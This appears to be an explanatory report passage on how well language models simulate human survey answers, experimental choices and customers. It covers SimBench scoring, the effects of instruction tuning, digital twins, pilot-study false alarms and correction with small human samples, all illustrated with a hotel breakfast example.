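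Huang relied on language models to label the replies and to decide who was right, and the conversations with challenges may differ in other ways from those with endorsements. The evidence for differences between simulators is stronger, because those comparisons used the same conversations. Luna and Sol gave different results even though they come from the same company, so a hotel testing how its agent handles an insistent guest can't assume that guests simulated by different models will behave alike.

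## Can a model reproduce how people answer and choose?

Companies and social scientists also want to simulate people answering surveys and taking part in experiments. The reference output is then a whole distribution of answers, whereas a simulated customer only has to be a realistic person for an agent to serve.

Suppose a hotel asks its guests when breakfast should start, and 60% say 7 am, 30% say 8 am and 10% say 9 am. A simulator with no information about individual guests can match the most people by always answering 7 am, which is right 60% of the time. If it instead gives the three answers in their true proportions, it is right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), but the hotel can then use the answers to work out how many cooks it needs at each hour.

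Training a simulator to match individual people can make it worse at reproducing the group. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the usual reward for exact matches with one that compares how often each answer occurs in simulated and real data within a demographic group. They compared within groups because a simulator can match the overall distribution while ignoring who is answering. The new reward reduced the gap between simulated and real distributions by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones, without making individual predictions less accurate.

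### How SimBench scores a distribution

The broadest test of this ability is SimBench (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025. It combines 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions answered by people from more than 130 countries. The questions cover political opinions, personality, gambles, moral dilemmas, jokes and factual puzzles. The model predicts the answers of everyone in a dataset in 7,167 test cases, and those of one group, such as people aged 30 to 49, in another 6,343.

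The score compares the model's prediction with a guess that gives every option an equal share:

S = 100 × (1 − Σ|Pᵢ − Qᵢ| / Σ|Pᵢ − Uᵢ|)

Pᵢ is the share of people who chose option i, Qᵢ is the share the model predicted, and Uᵢ is the equal share. For the breakfast question, the equal share is 33.3%, so guessing equal shares is off by a total of 26.7 + 3.3 + 23.3 = 53.3 points.

| Predicted shares for 7, 8 and 9 am | Total difference from the real shares | Score |
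|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 20 | 62.5 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 40 | 25 |
| 33.3% each | 53.3 | 0 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 80 | −50 |

A simulator in which every guest gives the most common answer scores worse than one with no information about guests. The published scores differ slightly from this calculation because Hu and colleagues divide by the average for the whole dataset, since the formula doesn't work when people split evenly.

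Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models tested, with 40.80. The best model from another company, GPT-4.1, scored 34.55. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. On the breakfast question, a model with a score of 40.80 would put about 16 of every 100 guests in the wrong category.

Larger models generally did better. Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of points. But the gain per doubling may be shrinking. Qwen2.5 scored −12.04 with 3 billion parameters, 23.76 with 32 billion, and only 27.61 with 72 billion.

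Extra reasoning time made almost no difference. It raised o4-mini's score from 27.77 to 28.99 and lowered Claude's from 40.80 to 39.46. The researchers suspect that careful reasoning poorly imitates people who answer quickly and by rule of thumb.

Scores also fell when the model had to predict the answers of a specific group. The drop was 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 4.97 for political groups and 1.24 for men or women. These figures probably exaggerate the usual difficulty, because the researchers picked questions on which the groups differ most.

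### Where instruction tuning helps and where it hurts

Companies turn a base model into an assistant by training it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagree on the answers. Their measure of disagreement, called normalized entropy, is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly split.

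Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a disagreement value of about 0.8. Above that, the tuned models did worse than the base models. The breakfast question has a value of 0.82, so tuning would be about as likely to hurt as to help.

Their explanation is that training penalizes a base model whenever it gives a low probability to something people actually wrote, so it learns to cover many views. Later training rewards preferred answers, and a model can get that reward by settling on one. They estimate that tuning adds about 6.5 points through its direct effect, probably better instruction following, and subtracts about 1.7 by narrowing the model's predictions.

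The researchers read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but asked tuned models to write out percentages. Some of the difference between the two kinds of model could come from how the researchers obtained the predictions.

### Predicting percentages or playing people

A model that writes "60% would choose 7 am" describes the guests as a group. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls this *estimation* and compares it with *emulation*, in which the model answers as one person after another and the researchers add up the answers. The comparison used 59 Pew Research Center survey questions about the economy. The table shows the average percentage of respondents that each model put in the wrong category, for the whole population and six groups within it.

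| | Estimation | Emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 23.6% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 21.3% | 45.8% |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 22.3% | 27.4% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B, tuned | 18.5% | 42.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.2% | not tested |
| Equal shares for every option | 27.1% | 27.1% |

The tuned models were better than the base models at estimating the answers but much worse at producing them one person at a time. Even the answers the base models produced barely beat giving every option an equal share by this measure. They did clearly better on a measure that treats choosing a neighbouring option as a smaller error.

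*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also found that models matched answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, much more closely when asked for a distribution of answers than when asked for single answers. The divergence from the real distribution was 0.011–0.023 when models gave distributions and 0.056–0.090 when they gave single answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

This is a reason not to treat SimBench scores as evidence about simulated people. A tuned model might correctly estimate that a third of guests dislike the early breakfast, yet have all 100 guests it simulates praise it. Drawing on the persona theory of Marks and colleagues, Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model plays an assistant who is playing a guest, which limits it to one kind of guest. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that tuning just makes the output less varied.

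### Newer models

The 45 models tested in SimBench are all old now. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) still cited 40.80 as the best SimBench score in November 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's result on the Pew questions would score about 48 under SimBench's formula, but those questions cover only one topic.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on economic games and a personality questionnaire. Given a person's demographic details, the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted 32.4% of questionnaire answers correctly. Given all of the person's other answers, the best model was Claude Opus 5, which predicted 49.0% correctly.

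They also combined the predictions for individuals into a distribution and compared its spread with that of the real answers. The standard deviation of Claude Opus 5's predictions was only 0.53 times that of people's answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.70 times. Centaur-70B, which other researchers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 0.93. It ranked second of 20 models at matching the distribution of answers but 18th at predicting individuals' answers.

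Part of the missing variety comes from the task, since a model that gives its best guess of each person's answer will produce less varied answers than the people do.

Fine-tuning on human data improved predictions of response distributions more than predictions of individual responses. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 650,000 examples, the models' results improved by 46–63% on distributions and by 4.0–12.3% on individuals.

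### What people do is harder to predict than what they say

On SimBench, the top models did best on ordinary survey questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67.2 on an American opinion survey but only 5.5 on choices between gambles. Hu and colleagues conclude that models simulate stated opinions better than choices. The pattern has exceptions, since the same model scored 70.7 on one set of moral dilemmas and −38.2 on another.

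All of these choices were hypothetical. Jung and An, who work for the company Sigmine, used real choices from a news site that had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. They took 2,892 pairs in which one headline had clearly received more clicks and asked models to identify it.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got more clicks | 72.1% |
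| Simple text classifier trained on clicks | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on clicks | 86.5% |

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model favored headlines that ask a question, but readers clicked those headlines less often. Records of how this audience behaved were more useful here than general knowledge of people.

On another news site, where the models were also given each reader's past clicks, the fine-tuned model only matched a prompted one. No text-only method predicted how long people would watch a video much better than chance.

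### Believable people and accurate ones

An older way to evaluate simulated people is to ask whether they are believable. SimulateBench, from *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (2023), measures this as consistency with a given profile and robustness to changes in the prompt. Both tests are useful, but neither compares the simulation with a real person's behaviour. A simulated guest described as a retired teacher with a dog could stay in character throughout and still answer questions about breakfast quite differently from real retired teachers with dogs.

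Asking people to tell real answers from simulated ones has a similar limit, because a rater looking at one answer can't see that the simulator gives the same answer for almost everybody. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of how researchers validate simulated participants, describes several studies that count raters' failure to spot the simulation as evidence of validity.

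### Copies of particular people

A stricter test is to simulate a specific person and compare the simulation's answers with that person's own. In 2024, Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people in depth and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered surveys and took part in experiments as that person. Hullman and colleagues report that the simulations predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. In 2025, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of 2,058 people. In behavioural economics experiments, the twins' accuracy was 88% of the people's own consistency.

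Neither figure is the share of answers that the simulation got right. It is a ratio:

normalized accuracy = share predicted correctly / share the person repeats

If people repeat 80% of their answers and the simulation predicts 68%, its normalized accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. This adjustment is reasonable because a simulator can hardly be expected to predict changes of mind. But it raises every score, including those of crude methods. If always giving the most common answer is right 56% of the time, that method has a normalized accuracy of 70%. The simulation's 15-point lead over that method is a better measure of what the interview contributed than the 85%.

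Normalized accuracy can also exceed 100%. Suppose that each day a guest has an 80% chance of picking 7 am and a 20% chance of picking 8 am. The guest's answers on two separate days match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A simulator that always predicts 7 am is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 118% (80/68), even though it never reproduces the variation in the guest's choices.

Simple baselines can be hard for language models to beat. *When Synthetic Users Fail* compared language models with four baselines: always giving the most common answer, giving the usual answer for the person's demographic group, and two standard statistical models. When predicting individual answers from two large surveys, the language models usually did worse than the baselines and at best tied with them. This result may not hold for simulations built from long interviews, which contain much more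 information about a person.

Training helps here too. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model fine-tuned on questionnaires, personal writing and published experiments. Chiron predicted individual answers and choices correctly 50.4% of the time on average across 29 areas of behaviour, compared with 39.3–41.8% for leading general-purpose models.

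### Pilot studies and predicted effects

The most popular argument for simulated participants is that they make cheap pilot studies. Before paying anyone, a researcher can run a planned experiment on a model to find confusing instructions and compare many versions. The researcher then tests only the promising versions on real people, so a mistake in the simulation wastes money but doesn't end up in the published result.

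Models can predict the results of experiments to some extent. Hullman and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues reran 156 published studies with language models and reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The correlation between simulated and human effect sizes was roughly 0.5 in that project and roughly 0.85 in another covering 70 survey experiments.

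Performance was worse on interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, a discount might increase breakfast sales to families but not to business travellers. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced 46–63% of the interactions.

The larger problem for pilot studies is false alarms. Cui and colleagues' models produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and pilots them on a model with that false alarm rate that also detects about 80% of real effects. The pilot would show effects for about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. About 10% of the ideas that passed would be good, the same share as before the pilot. Ranking the ideas by predicted effect size might work better, but ideas with similar effects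 would still be hard to rank.

The reduced variety in models' answers helps explain the false alarms. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. If a model gets both averages right but the standard deviation of its answers is only 0.53 times that of people's answers, d is almost twice as large as it is for people.

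Ye and colleagues tested models on 25 effects from eight studies. The general-purpose models' estimates of the effect size d were off by 1.25 to 3.90 on average, and Chiron's by 0.22. Chiron's error is much smaller, but many effects in social science have a d of only about 0.2 to 0.75, so an error of 0.22 can be as large as the effect itself.

### Stereotypes, prompts and memory

Critics also object that simulated groups are caricatures. In the Pew experiment, tuned models playing respondents roughly doubled the real differences among the six groups, which included Democrats, Republicans and Protestants. Base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which models' descriptions of life in a demographic group resembled what outsiders expected more than what members said. In Cui and colleagues' project, the share of main effects that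 models reproduced fell from 77% to 42% on sensitive topics such as race and gender.

Small changes to the prompt can also change the answer. When Jung and An asked a compressed version of Qwen3-8B which of two headlines it would click, it chose the same one in both orders for only 26.7% of pairs. Order changed Claude Haiku 5.5's choice less often, but its accuracy depended on the wording of the question. On pairs where it chose the same headline in both orders, it was right 67.1% of the time when asked which headline had got more clicks and 51.9% when asked which one it would click.

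An experiment's published results may also have been in the model's training text. If so, reproducing them is weak evidence that the model can predict the results of a new study. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and people, only one of which tested models on new scenarios.

A highly accurate simulator can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose it overestimates demand for breakfast by 3 points among business travellers and underestimates it by 3 points among families. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is right, but the difference between the groups is off by 6 points. In one simulation the review describes, labels that were 90% accurate led to an estimate with a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

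### Correcting the simulation with a small human sample

Statisticians have a partial answer, which is to measure the simulator's error on some real people and subtract it:

corrected average = simulated average for everyone − (simulated average for the sample − real average for the sample)

For example, a hotel wants to know how many of its 10,000 past guests would pay for breakfast. The model predicts 48%. The hotel then asks 200 of those guests, chosen at random, and 34% say yes. The model had predicted 50% for those 200, which is 16 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all the guests is 48 − 16 = 32%.

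This removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is, as long as the 200 guests are typical of the 10,000 and the model wasn't trained on their answers. A poor model can still make the estimate noisier than one based on the 200 answers alone, so newer methods give the simulated answers less weight when they are less informative.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real answers from the same people. For an average, with the best weighting and an almost unlimited supply of simulated answers,

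effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number of real people. With a correlation of 0.35, the 200 guests are worth about 228. To be worth 400, they would need a correlation of about 0.71.

Actual gains have been close to the lower figure. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. Another project, which used 100 human answers to large social surveys, gained up to 14%.

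The method therefore can't replace the human sample, and the hotel might find it easier to ask 28 more guests. The method makes more sense where each participant is expensive, as in some health research. The correction is also specific to the question and the population, so to compare families with business travellers, the hotel needs enough real answers from both.

### Simulated societies

Some researchers also let many simulated people interact, to watch opinions spread or try out a policy. In an early example from 2023, Park and colleagues gave agents memories and let them live together in a small virtual town. People then rated how believable the agents were. Such ratings have the same weakness for groups as they do for individuals.

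A good SimBench score wouldn't validate such a society either, because each SimBench question is asked separately. In a society, one agent's answer becomes part of another's input, so mistakes can spread as they do in a rollout. Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help, because agents that run on the same model share its biases and can all be wrong in the same direction.

Researchers usually check whether the simulated society reproduces something already known, such as last year's hotel bookings. Suppose two simulations of a town both match the bookings month by month, but guests ignore the price in one, while in the other every extra £1 a night reduces bookings by 2%. Rooms cost £100 a night all last year, so we can't tell from the records which simulation is right. If the council proposes a tax of £5 a night, the first predicts no change and the second predicts a 10% fall.

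Hullman and colleagues call the general approach "validate-then-simulate" and object that agreement in one setting can't rule out bias in another. Some of its supporters want to use it where no human data exist, such as to predict future attitudes. If the question is how people will feel under a new policy, for example, researchers can't correct the results with a human sample because nobody has lived under that policy yet.

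The council could test both simulations on an earlier price change that neither was built to match, although the language model's training data may include the outcome. The council would learn more by recording each simulation's forecast, introducing the tax in one district and then counting the bookings.
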